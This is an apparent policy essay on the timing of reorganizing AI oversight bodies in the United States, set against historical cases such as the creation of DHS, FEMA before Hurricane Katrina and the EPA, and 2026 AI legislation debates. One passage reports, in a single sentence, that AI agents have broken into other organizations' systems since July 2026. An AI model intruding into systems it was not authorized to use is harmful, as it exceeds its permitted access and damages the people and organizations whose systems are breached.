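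An oversight body created early may also fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. Before any harm is visible, the companies are often the only outsiders paying close attention, and they hold most of the information and employ most of the experts. Collingridge thought experts in this position tended to be too optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the large organizations that commissioned their work.

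Supporters of early building can reply that waiting makes this worse. Vaintrob argues that a government without experienced staff is more vulnerable to private influence, and Watney warns that one without prepared ideas may end up passing rules written by the industry when a crisis comes. This is a good reply, but some of the proposed measures would increase the danger. Winter and Bullock suggest calling on a reserve of private-sector experts in an emergency, and Watney wants engineers to move from AI companies into government and back. People who expect to return to a company may hesitate to anger it. Watney's broader plan includes independent auditors and a better-staffed Congress, which would at least give the body some critics who do not work for the developers.

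Winter and Bullock take the possible abuse of new powers more seriously than any other objection. A regulator with new powers may start to see reasons to use them everywhere, and a government might use its powers to punish its enemies. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, in which the government appeared to turn powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic company over a contract. But they admit that a government might need to do the same things in a real emergency. They therefore left wider emergency powers off their list. They kept to measures that are much harder to misuse, such as testing and whistleblower protection, and they rely on elected politicians to watch over the agencies.

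That last safeguard is weak in the United States, where the White House is both one of the two overseers they name and the most likely source of abuse. In June the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and unfair business practices, at will. A reader of Bullock (2026), a short restatement of the essay, thought this would make it very difficult to build the expert staff that the strategy needs. The ruling changes less for the American testing centre, which is already part of a department under the president.

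A better answer to the worry about abuse is that the American government already has blunt powers over AI companies, as its use of export controls against Anthropic showed. A competent testing centre would not have added to those powers, but it could have told officials whether Anthropic's models were dangerous. Winter and Bullock argue more generally that a better-informed government can be less heavy-handed in an emergency. This assumes that officials want the information, which a testing centre cannot guarantee.

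Parson acknowledges that letting agencies update the rules weakens democratic accountability, as do Winter and Bullock, who would limit what Congress delegates and keep the agencies answerable to it. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government might improvise something far less democratic, such as a secret national project to build advanced AI.

Finally, preparation needs funding that few people will defend before any harm has occurred. Watney sees essentially no downside to funding the American centre properly, and blames inertia and low political salience for the shortfall. Winter and Bullock count it as an advantage that taxpayers would bear the costs instead of AI companies, so the industry has little reason to object. But there may also be nobody fighting for the money. Even the House committee that unanimously backed the American centre settled for less than a quarter of Watney's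 figure.

Watney replies that skilled advocates can overcome low salience by building support in both parties and having detailed proposals ready for the next policy window. Britain funded a large institute before any disaster, so neglect is not inevitable. The American record since July 2026 is less encouraging, because AI agents have broken into other organizations' systems and the bill still has not moved. Watney also wonders whether people could build a testing body outside government, where it might grow faster, and bring it into the bureaucracy if the need arose. That would avoid the budget problem, but it would delay the reorganization until the middle of a crisis.

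## The case for reorganizing during the crisis itself

Some reformers would reorganize an oversight body during a crisis because they doubt it can happen at any other time. They admit that this is disruptive. But a crisis convinces people that the present structure has failed, which years of critical reports may not have done, and it makes legislators who had ignored the problem willing to vote on it. Legislators lose interest as the danger passes, so a reform postponed until a quieter year usually never happens.

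Anyone who advises waiting has to allow for the possibility that the reorganization never happens. The imaginary reorganization from the earlier sections loses two months' work over a ten-month transition and then improves the body's work by 25 percent. If the crisis lasts as long as the transition, and a month's work during it is worth four ordinary months, reorganizing at once would gain 4.5 months of ordinary work over five years compared with never reorganizing. Waiting a year for calm would gain 7.5 months, but only if the government then went ahead. If the chance of that is below 60 percent, the government should reorganize now.

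### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such opportunities in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists develop proposals, some of which go unused for years. Elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets advocates bring all three together.

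Kingdon argues that policy windows close quickly. They close when the event that opened them drops out of the news, when sympathetic officials leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready. They can also close because legislators have passed something and feel they have dealt with the matter, so passing a weak law may end the chance to pass a stronger one.

This gives limited support to improvising in a crisis, because the people who benefit from a window for reform are those who already have a plan. The advice to reform during a crisis therefore depends on somebody having done the design work beforehand. Kingdon also noted that some windows open on a schedule, with elections, budgets and expiring laws. The five-year limit in the House bill on CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would create such a window without a disaster.

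A better test of the policy window theory would include the reforms that failed, because once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a window must have been open.

### A century of American reorganizations

Balogh, Grisinger and Zelikow (2002) reviewed a century of US executive branch reorganizations in *Making Democracy Work*, written for the University of Virginia's Miller Center in July 2002, while Congress was debating a homeland security department. They included failures, and judged each reform by whether the government adopted its main features and whether it then achieved what its advocates wanted.

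The study counted only changes that affected several agencies, aimed at long-term results and were important enough for the president's personal attention. It also looked closely at how the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education started up. Moving CAISI, a centre of about 30 people, would probably not have qualified, so the findings apply to it only loosely.

Balogh and colleagues report a "stark contrast" between reorganizations that began in a crisis and those that began in calmer times. They do not define a crisis precisely, and they concede that most advocates of a big reorganization claim to be facing one. Their clearest cases are the rare occasions when Congress gave the president emergency powers to reorganize. It did so during the Korean War and on three earlier occasions:

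- In 1918 the Overman Act let Woodrow Wilson redistribute work among agencies for the war.
- In March 1933, during the Depression, Congress gave the president broad powers to reorganize for two years.
- In December 1941 Congress passed the War Powers Act eleven days after Pearl Harbor.

These cases support the claim that legislatures act quickly under pressure. But the three earlier grants of power were temporary, and the laws from the two world wars expired six months after each war ended. Presidents also tended to set up temporary bodies. Franklin Roosevelt used a series of them to run war production and created the strongest, the Office of War Mobilization, long after Pearl Harbor.

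Permanent reorganizations were much slower and generally took "years if not decades" to implement fully. In 1947 Congress began to unify the armed forces, partly in response to Pearl Harbor, but the first law did little to improve how they were managed. The decisive reform, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, came almost forty years later. Balogh and colleagues also found that nearly every new agency had early difficulties, and that its capacity to deal with the original problem might well fall at first.

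Reform in calm periods usually went badly too. Agencies, congressional committees and interest groups had adapted to the existing structure and fought to keep it. Ronald Reagan's commission on government waste, for example, made 2,478 recommendations. Reagan accepted many of them, but most required legislation that Congress did not pass. Most presidents who tried to reorganize the government decided by the end of their term that it had not been worth the political trouble.

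Between 1949 and 1980, however, presidents sent Congress more than 100 reorganization plans under a procedure that let plans take effect without a new law unless Congress vetoed them. The vast majority took effect. Some were trivial, but one created the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The procedure fell out of use after the Supreme Court ruled the veto unconstitutional. Reform in a calm period may therefore be hard partly because it requires passing a law, and a legislature could make the procedure easier without waiting for a crisis.

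The EPA came from the same procedure, but also from what the review calls a national perception of crisis over pollution. Richard Nixon proposed it in July 1970, and it opened that December with offices from several departments. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, adopted a three-phase plan. The agency would first keep five inherited offices much as they were and add three new ones, then merge the five into two, and finally replace those with offices organized by function, such as enforcement. A week after taking office, Ruckelshaus gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to comply with water pollution laws. The third phase never happened because he did not want to take resources away from enforcement.

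This is a promising model for reorganizing during a crisis, because it quickly changed who was in charge and left the working teams mostly alone. But it also caused conflict within the agency. Scientists who had come from the Department of Agriculture saw their job as making sure pesticides worked, and the agency's new lawyers thought they were too close to the industry. The two groups were still fighting in 1976, when three of the lawyers resigned. An AI oversight body that combined testers from a standards institute with staff from an intelligence agency could have a similar problem.

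The review could not settle whether reforms made in a crisis turn out better or worse, because hardly anyone had studied the results of reorganizations. It does suggest that failed attempts are useful, because years of debate push both sides towards agreement on what the problem is. A government that acts in haste does so without the analysis that debate produces.

### What politicians do with a crisis

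Reorganizing in a crisis also lets politicians pursue aims that have little to do with the crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush at first opposed creating a homeland security department. He later proposed one that went far beyond any other plan, and the resulting department had nearly a quarter of a million employees. In *Crisis bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) try to explain both his reversal and the department's size.

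In their model, politicians fight over an agency's structure because it affects how the agency uses its powers. In ordinary times, interest groups and senior legislators can usually protect an arrangement that suits them. A crisis weakens the interest groups' influence because the public is watching and wants action, although senior legislators still protect their committees' jurisdiction. Because nobody can be sure how a large reorganization will turn out, a president can support one that looks like a response to the crisis and also serves other goals.

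One such goal may be to weaken programmes that the president dislikes but could not easily repeal. The president can do this by moving an agency into a security department and giving it security work without more money, so that it has to take resources from its older duties, or "legacy mandates." If an agency spends $100 million a year on those duties and the new work costs $30 million, it has $70 million left for them, a 30 percent cut that no legislator had to vote for. The model predicts such cuts for duties like the Coast Guard's environmental regulation.

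The evidence comes from how the administration designed the department and bargained over it. Cohen and colleagues make three main points:

- The administration pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides had identified risks to security in the merger.
- Legislators and agency staff understood that the merger threatened the older duties.
- The White House promised that the department would need no new money, and it was willing to consider including even the bodies that regulate nuclear power and aviation.

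They argue that the last of these choices makes little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older work. A simpler reason they give for the reversal is that Bush did not want to be on the losing side of a major legislative fight. *Crisis in Bureaucracy*, their summary of the argument, adds that the domestic goals seem to have come at the expense of homeland security.

The inference about motives is the weakest part of this argument. The promise of no new spending may have been a way to win votes, and the White House may have expected too much from putting related agencies together. Cohen and colleagues leave open how far Bush and his advisers planned the damage. But the prediction does not depend on motives, because an agency with more duties and the same budget has to do less of something. The people fighting over the department saw this too. Balogh and colleagues observed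 at the time that those who wanted the Coast Guard to concentrate on boaters and fishermen wanted it to stay in the Department of Transportation.

Most of this objection applies to broad, unfunded mergers, not to crises. The Coast Guard had many older duties to lose, but a body with one task and its own budget would have none. The article's other examples, Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Department of Energy, did not follow a sudden attack, so presidents apparently do not need such an attack to use reorganization this way.

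Small transfers can have the same effect, though. If the government moved CAISI to the NSA with its current budget, tests of hacking ability would probably crowd out the center's other work. Congress could reduce that risk by writing those other duties into law and funding them separately.

The rest of the objection does apply to crisis reform in general. When a bill looks likely to pass, politicians try to attach other aims to it, and keeping the reorganization narrow does not prevent this. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, left CAISSI in place but paired new funding for it with an override of state laws. A legislator who thinks the chance to pass a reform will soon be gone will find it hard to refuse such a trade.

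### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known recent case for acting under pressure. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

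At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation but still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" would carry out mandatory testing. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, through "a well-defined administrative process." The quoted passages don't specify which agency would have this power.

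An earlier bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers was more specific. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that it put the Commerce Department in charge but required it to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reports that blocking would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The November principles seem to leave more of the decision to officials.

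CAISI already belongs to the Commerce Department, so it could stay there under either version. But if it carried out the mandatory tests, its mission would change from helping companies that volunteer to gathering evidence that the government could use against them, which would be a reorganization even if CAISI didn't move. Companies would probably be more guarded with its staff, although they would have less freedom to refuse testing.

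Hashim wrote that the policy window "feels wide open" but worries that the October bill could close it. The bill would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on advanced AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill's language on state laws.

Amodei would also slow the growth of AI capabilities while the institutions catch up. One of the principles would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule would make reorganizing mid-crisis less dangerous, because fewer new models would arrive while the oversight body was weak. But the wait would be shorter than a ten-month transition, and somebody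 would have to enforce the rule during that time.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, disagrees about both the urgency and the need for new institutions. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Companies would then pay for the harm their products cause, and the government would not need a new body to approve models. This could work for ordinary harms, but it would do little about a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

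Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates. Sacks objects that only large developers can absorb the fixed costs of the rules. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion, but 20 percent if it earned $50 million.

How serious this is depends on whom the law covers. The October bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but acknowledged that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. His prediction is a good objection to a fixed threshold, since computing power gets cheaper. It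 is weaker against the November principles, which are about frontier models and companies, and a revenue threshold like the $500 million in the June draft would address much of it. Safety advocates would reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

The case for calling the October bill capture in the usual sense is stronger. It would have let outside evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, pointed out that the evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

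So far, alarm about AI has not produced legislation. In mid-September, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's first essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws at the start of December. In Kingdon's terms, Washington has a recognized problem and several proposals, but not yet the political conditions for acting on them. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although a Columbia University professor told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed.

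The fear of missing a window is therefore a reason to hurry with a legal power to block dangerous models, which probably needs an act of Congress. It hardly applies to moving CAISSI's officials under the White House, because that took only a request, which the administration could have made at any time.

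## The case for adding and spreading oversight instead of moving it

A government can add to its oversight without reorganizing the existing body. It can line up reserve staff for emergencies, give courts and other institutions overlapping powers, or build a successor while the old body keeps working. Supporters of this approach think most of the danger in a reorganization comes from dismantling a working arrangement before its replacement is ready. If an addition fails, the government still has its original arrangement.

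### Reserve staff

An oversight body needs far more specialists in an emergency than in an ordinary month. Surge capacity is the ability to bring them in quickly and let them go afterwards. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025, concludes that the US government lacks this ability. In a crisis, the government would need outside experts within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months.

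Hiring everyone permanently would not solve this, according to LawAI. Hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and the people who know the newest systems best are usually those still working on them at the companies. US law offers three main routes for bringing such people in temporarily, and all three have awkward limits:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, and their employers can go on paying them. It excludes companies, where much of the expertise is.
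- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, including AI companies. These appointees may not do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages, so a testing centre that simply needed more testers might not be able to use this route.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work. One of its provisions, for critical needs, may be the quickest of all, but those appointments are very short and the government has to pay the whole salary on its ordinary scale.

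Security clearances cause further delay. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only citizens can get one, and many AI experts in the United States are not citizens. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Few people would sell their shares for three weeks of government work, but someone who keeps them might be testing a rival's model. Agencies could compete for the same few people, and companies may refuse to lend staff just when a crisis makes them most valuable.

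LawAI's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. The government would select and clear its members in advance, and they would keep their ordinary jobs and train together perhaps twice a year. They could serve for up to 130 days a year under looser conflict-of-interest rules. A single office would assign them, so agencies would not have to bid against each other. LawAI also recommends five smaller steps:

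- an inventory of the experts that agencies already employ
- contracts signed before a crisis, which the US disaster agency already uses
- a new hiring route that covers companies
- faster clearances
- more recruiters who understand AI

A reserve cannot replace a standing body, because somebody has to direct the reservists and judge their work. Federal rules require such supervision for contractors, and the officials and experts LawAI interviewed warned that temporary recruits have trouble filling management roles. CAISI's staff of about 30 could perhaps direct 30 reservists, but hardly 300. LawAI considered basing the corps at the institute that houses CAISI, but worried that CAISI was too small and already had too much to do.

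People who disagree about much else support the idea. In March 2026, Mahmood (2026) proposed a part-time reserve of technologists in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for a pro-Trump institute. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to begin setting up a strategic reserve of outside AI experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* welcomes the president's reserve but objects that it may not survive a change of administration, because it has neither its own funding nor a basis in statute. The memorandum is also mainly about helping soldiers and intelligence officers use AI. Unless somebody reserves places for testers, the experts may spend their time on that instead of checking developers' models.

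A reserve also doesn't help retain permanent staff. Government Executive (2025) reported that AI experts recruited under President Biden were among the hundreds of thousands of people who left federal service that year.

### Spreading powers beyond the executive

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it keeps doing its most important work after a part fails, as an aeroplane can land after losing an engine. The 2026 Asterisk essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies this idea to American AI oversight, which depends heavily on the president and the departments under him. For example, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in the first week of his second term. The essay recommends that Congress give some of the oversight work to institutions that a president cannot shut down, and illustrates this with two proposals.

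The first concerns whistleblowers. Like Winter and Bullock, the essay calls for protecting employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. Many whistleblower statutes do not protect them. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that only a few states use the better standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting such a danger or an AI security flaw.

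The bill also gives whistleblowers another option if the Department of Labor is unfriendly to them. If the department has not made a final decision on a complaint within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court, as the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains. The department could still reject the complaint hastily before the deadline, but it would then have to defend its decision on the record.

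An employee's warning can reach the government on the first day, which matters because the technology changes every month. The six-month deadline applies to the complaint about how the employee was treated. A more serious limit than the deadline is that a court cannot test a model. The bill would make it safer to give the government information, but the government would still need people who can tell whether the information is right.

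Asterisk's other proposal would spread technical expertise. Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house advisory office it funded from 1972 until 1995, or create a new one. It could also pay for a network of experts to help state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* explains that attorneys general need help because they have to separate honest AI companies from ones that exaggerate what their products do, and they cannot wait until the technology is better understood.

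Neither arrangement would be as secure as intended. The Office of Technology Assessment had a basis in statute and still lost its budget. Asterisk proposes running the network for the states from the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss at will, so the statute would have to protect the experts from the commission as well. Asterisk also concedes that the network would probably need a Democratic president, which would rule it out before 2029.

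A second overseer adds more safety if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose two bodies each miss one danger in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one danger in 25. But if half of each body's misses happen because a developer withheld the same information from both, they will both miss about one in nine. Congress's advisers and CAISI would answer to different people, which helps if the White House suppresses a finding, but not if both rely on what the same company chooses to show them.

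### Building the successor first

Sometimes an existing body is so badly placed that a government will want to move its work after all. It can still avoid a gap in oversight by adding the new team before removing the old one. A staged transfer of a testing centre might work like this:

1. The new team tests the same models as the old one for several months, without seeing the old team's results first. This is parallel running.
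2. An outside auditor compares the results. The auditor also gives the new team a model with a hidden dangerous ability, to see whether the team finds it. The new team takes over only the kinds of testing that it has shown it can do, perhaps hacking first and biology later.
3. The old body keeps each power and each agreement with a developer until its successor has used the replacement. The law ends the old power at that point instead of on a fixed date.

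William Ruckelshaus did part of this when he kept five inherited offices at the Environmental Protection Agency much as they were. Britain, too, split its financial regulator in stages. The American government had less time after September 2001, when it created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport screening.

Money is a fairly small obstacle. At CAISSI's 2026 budget of $10 million a year, a second team of the same size would cost about $8 million for ten months. Staff are harder to find, and the obvious source is the old body. If the new team hired six of CAISSI's 30 people at the start, and the centre replaced them steadily over ten months, the transition would lose one month of normal work, half the loss in the earlier hypothetical reorganization. If the new team hired twelve, the loss would be two months, and running the teams in parallel would save no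 work compared with reorganizing.

The people who stay would also know their jobs were ending. A government could promise them places in the new body or pay them to remain until the handover, but it would have to do so at the start. The government would also need the developers' cooperation, since CAISSI's agreements are voluntary and a company could decline to let a second team in.

### Lessons from international organizations

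Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether one international organization or many should govern AI. They drew six criteria from the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and found that some favored a single organization while others favored several. Some of their lessons also apply within one country.

| Criterion | Between countries, according to Cihon and colleagues | Inside one country |
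|---|---|---|
| **Political power** | A central body has more influence over governments and rival organizations. | Applies: a small unit has little weight against a large developer. |
| **Efficiency and participation** | Many bodies duplicate work, and small participants cannot attend every meeting. | Applies, especially to hiring AI experts. |
| **Slowness and brittleness** | A central body takes long to create and may adapt badly afterwards. | Slowness applies less, brittleness fully. |
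| **Breadth against depth** | Strict rules discourage countries from joining. | Applies to voluntary schemes, since the law can compel companies. |
| **Forum shopping** | Countries take an issue to whichever body suits them. | Applies where companies can choose whom to work with. |
| **Coordination** | Separate bodies may clash or learn to cooperate. | Easier, because a legislature can settle disputes. |

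The examples of slowness come from treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. These examples are a weak argument against a single national body, because a national government can create one without other countries' agreement. The European Commission also created the EU AI Office by its own decision.

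A better argument for spreading oversight is that a central body can be brittle. Lobbyists have only one target, and the features that make the body stable can stop it adapting to a new problem. Cihon and colleagues write that "the regime might break before it bends." A dispersed system fails completely only if all its parts fail together. However, Cihon and colleagues also point out that powerful groups can afford to send people to every forum and weaker ones cannot. A large AI developer could lobby five agencies at once, while a small campaign group would struggle to follow two.

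Forum shopping can help or harm. Rich countries resisted one United Nations body's work on intellectual property by moving the issue to another organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines got their ban by moving to a new forum. In the United States, a developer could offer early access to whichever agency it expected to be most lenient. A whistleblower who goes to court because the Department of Labor has done nothing is also forum shopping, but in that case the choice is intended. It therefore seems sensible to let employees choose their overseer while giving developers as little choice as possible.

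Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and they recommend watching whether existing bodies cooperate before creating one. Their examples illustrate the criteria well but do not show how often centralized or fragmented oversight succeeds.

### What several overseers would cost

Developers would face repeated requests for the same information, and the requests might conflict. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to use hydrofluorocarbons, which caused a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases. Similarly, one agency might require a developer to publish a test result that another wanted to keep secret. A government can reduce the burden by having developers file once, in a form that every authorized body can read. But if all the bodies rely on that one filing, they will all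 miss whatever it leaves out, so at least one of them should be able to run its own tests.

Responsibility can also become unclear. If two agencies are both allowed to test for biological risks, each may assume the other has done it. The whistleblower bill suggests a way to prevent this by naming one body to act first and another that can step in after a deadline. For a dangerous model, the deadline would have to be days instead of months.

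Competition for experts is the hardest problem to avoid. Suppose a country has ten people who can test for a particular danger, and a proper test takes four of them. A single body could run two tests at once. Three bodies with three, three and four of these people could run only one. A reserve corps would add people, but most of them would still be working somewhere else. This competition is a good reason to spread the legal powers, since courts and whistleblowers do not each need a team of evaluators, but to keep the testers together, as Britain has done by expanding a single institute.

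Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority could slow a future administration with good policies, but argues that concentrated power is more dangerous. The delay depends largely on whether each body can act alone. Adding bodies speeds up an urgent test if any one of them can order it, but slows it down if all of them have to agree. In an emergency, that delay could be worse than having one mediocre overseer.

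Finally, temporary units tend to persist. Congress can give them an expiry date, as it did with emergency powers in the two world wars. LawAI notes that such dates make planning harder for agencies but give Congress a clear occasion to change or extend what it created. In a staged transfer, the expiry date should apply to the new team, not to the old body's powers. If the new team has not passed its tests by that date, it closes and the old body continues its work.

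## What happened when US security agencies were merged after September 2001

The United States reorganized its security agencies in three ways after the attacks of September 2001. In November 2001 Congress created a new body, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), to screen airline passengers. A year later it merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and in December 2004 it put a coordinator, the Director of National Intelligence, above the intelligence agencies. TSA met a deadline that many people had thought impossible. DHS failed its first major test, Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, though investigators disagreed about how much the merger contributed to the failure.

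### Creating the department

The plan for a merger was older than the attacks. In early 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, recommended a homeland security agency. They wanted to build it around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters. Once President Bush had dropped his opposition to a new department, the government moved fast, as the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023) show:

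- 6 June 2002: Bush proposed the department. The House of Representatives gave nine committees until 12 July to comment on the bill, and voted on 26 July.
- 25 November 2002: after the Senate had finally passed the bill, Bush signed the Homeland Security Act and issued a reorganization plan the same day.
- 30 January 2003: Bush amended the plan, six days after Tom Ridge took office as the first secretary.
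- March 2003: most of the agencies moved into the department, which began with about 180,000 employees.

Congress had allowed 60 days between when the law was signed and when the department opened. Ridge later said that a private company would probably have had a year or a year and a half. Thad Allen, then the Coast Guard's chief of staff, said that on Ridge's first day the whole department was one man in a double cubicle. The Coast Guard lent Ridge a travel card.

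Allen's story comes from the Partnership for Public Service's *Securing the Future* (2011), an interview study that the nonprofit carried out with the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The study illustrates how much work a merger creates. Officials spent three years sorting out more than 2,000 services that the agencies' old departments had provided, from passports to telephone switching. They inherited seven payroll systems, 17 unions and 19 systems for evaluating employees. The department's chief information officer, who should have been working out how to share intelligence, got calls about broken BlackBerries.

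Some of this was avoidable. Stephen McHale, TSA's deputy administrator at the time, said the department began breaking up the customs and immigration services before it had organized its own headquarters. He would have organized the headquarters first and left the incoming agencies alone until their new superiors understood them.

Most of the people interviewed still thought that creating DHS was right and well worth the effort, but they were not a neutral group. Of the 24 outside contributors the study names, seven worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and nearly all the others had helped to create or run DHS or the intelligence coordinator's office. None came from FEMA. People who have spent years building a department tend to think it was worth building, so their admissions about the damage are better evidence than their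 overall verdict. They acknowledged that the merger at first caused overlapping missions, confusion about who was responsible for what, and unhappy staff. In 2005 and 2007, DHS came 29th out of 30 in the Partnership's rankings of large federal employers.

### How long the merger took

In September 2002, GAO brought together people who had managed or studied large mergers, and GAO (2002) reported their advice to Congress eleven days before Bush signed the law. It warned that productivity falls at first in large private mergers. GAO's earlier work suggested that a major change often takes at least five to seven years to complete. Mergers in government can be harder still, because more people have a say and managers have less freedom.

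Participants in the forum agreed on nine practices, such as setting public deadlines and appointing a team to manage the change full time. They also favoured quick decisions, reasoning that getting 80 percent of them right early was better than getting all of them right later. A follow-up, GAO's *Results-Oriented Cultures* (2003), recommended that leaders balance the merger against the need to keep delivering services.

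DHS did not take all of this advice. Two years after the merger, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2005) checked the department against three of the nine practices and found only some progress. The department had set up an integration office but had not put it in charge of the integration. By then many of the first leaders, including Ridge, had left or were leaving.

GAO also keeps a list of government activities at high risk of serious failure or waste. GAO said it added the DHS merger in 2003 because several of the 22 agencies already had management problems and a failure could seriously harm national security. It narrowed the entry only in 2013, when it found "considerable progress" in turning the agencies into a single department, according to Government Executive (2013). GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) still listed the department's computer systems and financial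 management as high risk, 22 years after the merger.

The list probably exaggerates how long the merger did harm, because it tracks management weaknesses, some of which the agencies had before they merged. A department with poor accounts can also still guard a border effectively. GAO's estimate of five to seven years is for large organizations, and a testing centre of 30 people has far fewer payrolls to combine. However, GAO (2007) noted that even reorganizations less strenuous than this one could take that long.

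A long transition can lose a lot of work even if the body's capacity never falls far. The hypothetical 40 percent cut in the earlier sections lost two months' work. If capacity fell by only 15 percent but took six years to recover in a straight line, the loss would be half of 0.15 times 72, or 5.4 months. A disaster could also happen during those six years, while the body was weakened.

The intelligence coordinator's office grew more cautiously. It took almost two years to reach full capacity, partly because it focused on current threats. It avoided the upheaval of a merger but had little power over the agencies' budgets and staff. Michael Hayden, the first deputy director, urged the director, John Negroponte, to reallocate $20 million just to show that he could, but Negroponte preferred to build consensus. Negotiating a plan to make senior staff work outside their own agencies took two and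 a half years, and the plan went ahead only because the main agencies' heads at the time knew and trusted each other.

### FEMA from the merger to Hurricane Katrina

FEMA was a small agency with about 2,500 permanent employees. After its poor response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, outside reviewers called it "a patient in triage" and suggested abolishing it if it could not change. President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, who reorganized it internally and made it widely admired without moving it to another department. Light attributed part of the recovery to FEMA's decision to drop civil defence and concentrate on natural disasters. In June 2002 he advised Congress to leave FEMA where it was, but Congress put it in a department whose main concern was terrorism.

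Two congressional inquiries traced what happened next. A House select committee on Katrina published *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), and the Senate's homeland security committee published *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), which has a chapter on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

FEMA first lost some of its work. Bush had wanted it to run all preparation for terrorist attacks, but Congress gave part of that job to an office from the Justice Department. In January 2004 Ridge moved many of FEMA's grants for state and local preparation to the same office, over the objections of FEMA's head, Michael Brown. The grants had involved FEMA in the states' plans and exercises. Alabama's emergency director said that without them, the states saw FEMA's staff only when there was a disaster. The law also required FEMA to write the national disaster response plan, but DHS gave the job to TSA, which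 hired a contractor, and later to the secretary's staff.

In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work too. Several experts approved, including Light, who thought a single office for preparedness made sense. The change took effect in October, after the storm, so it can't have done much to cause the failure in August.

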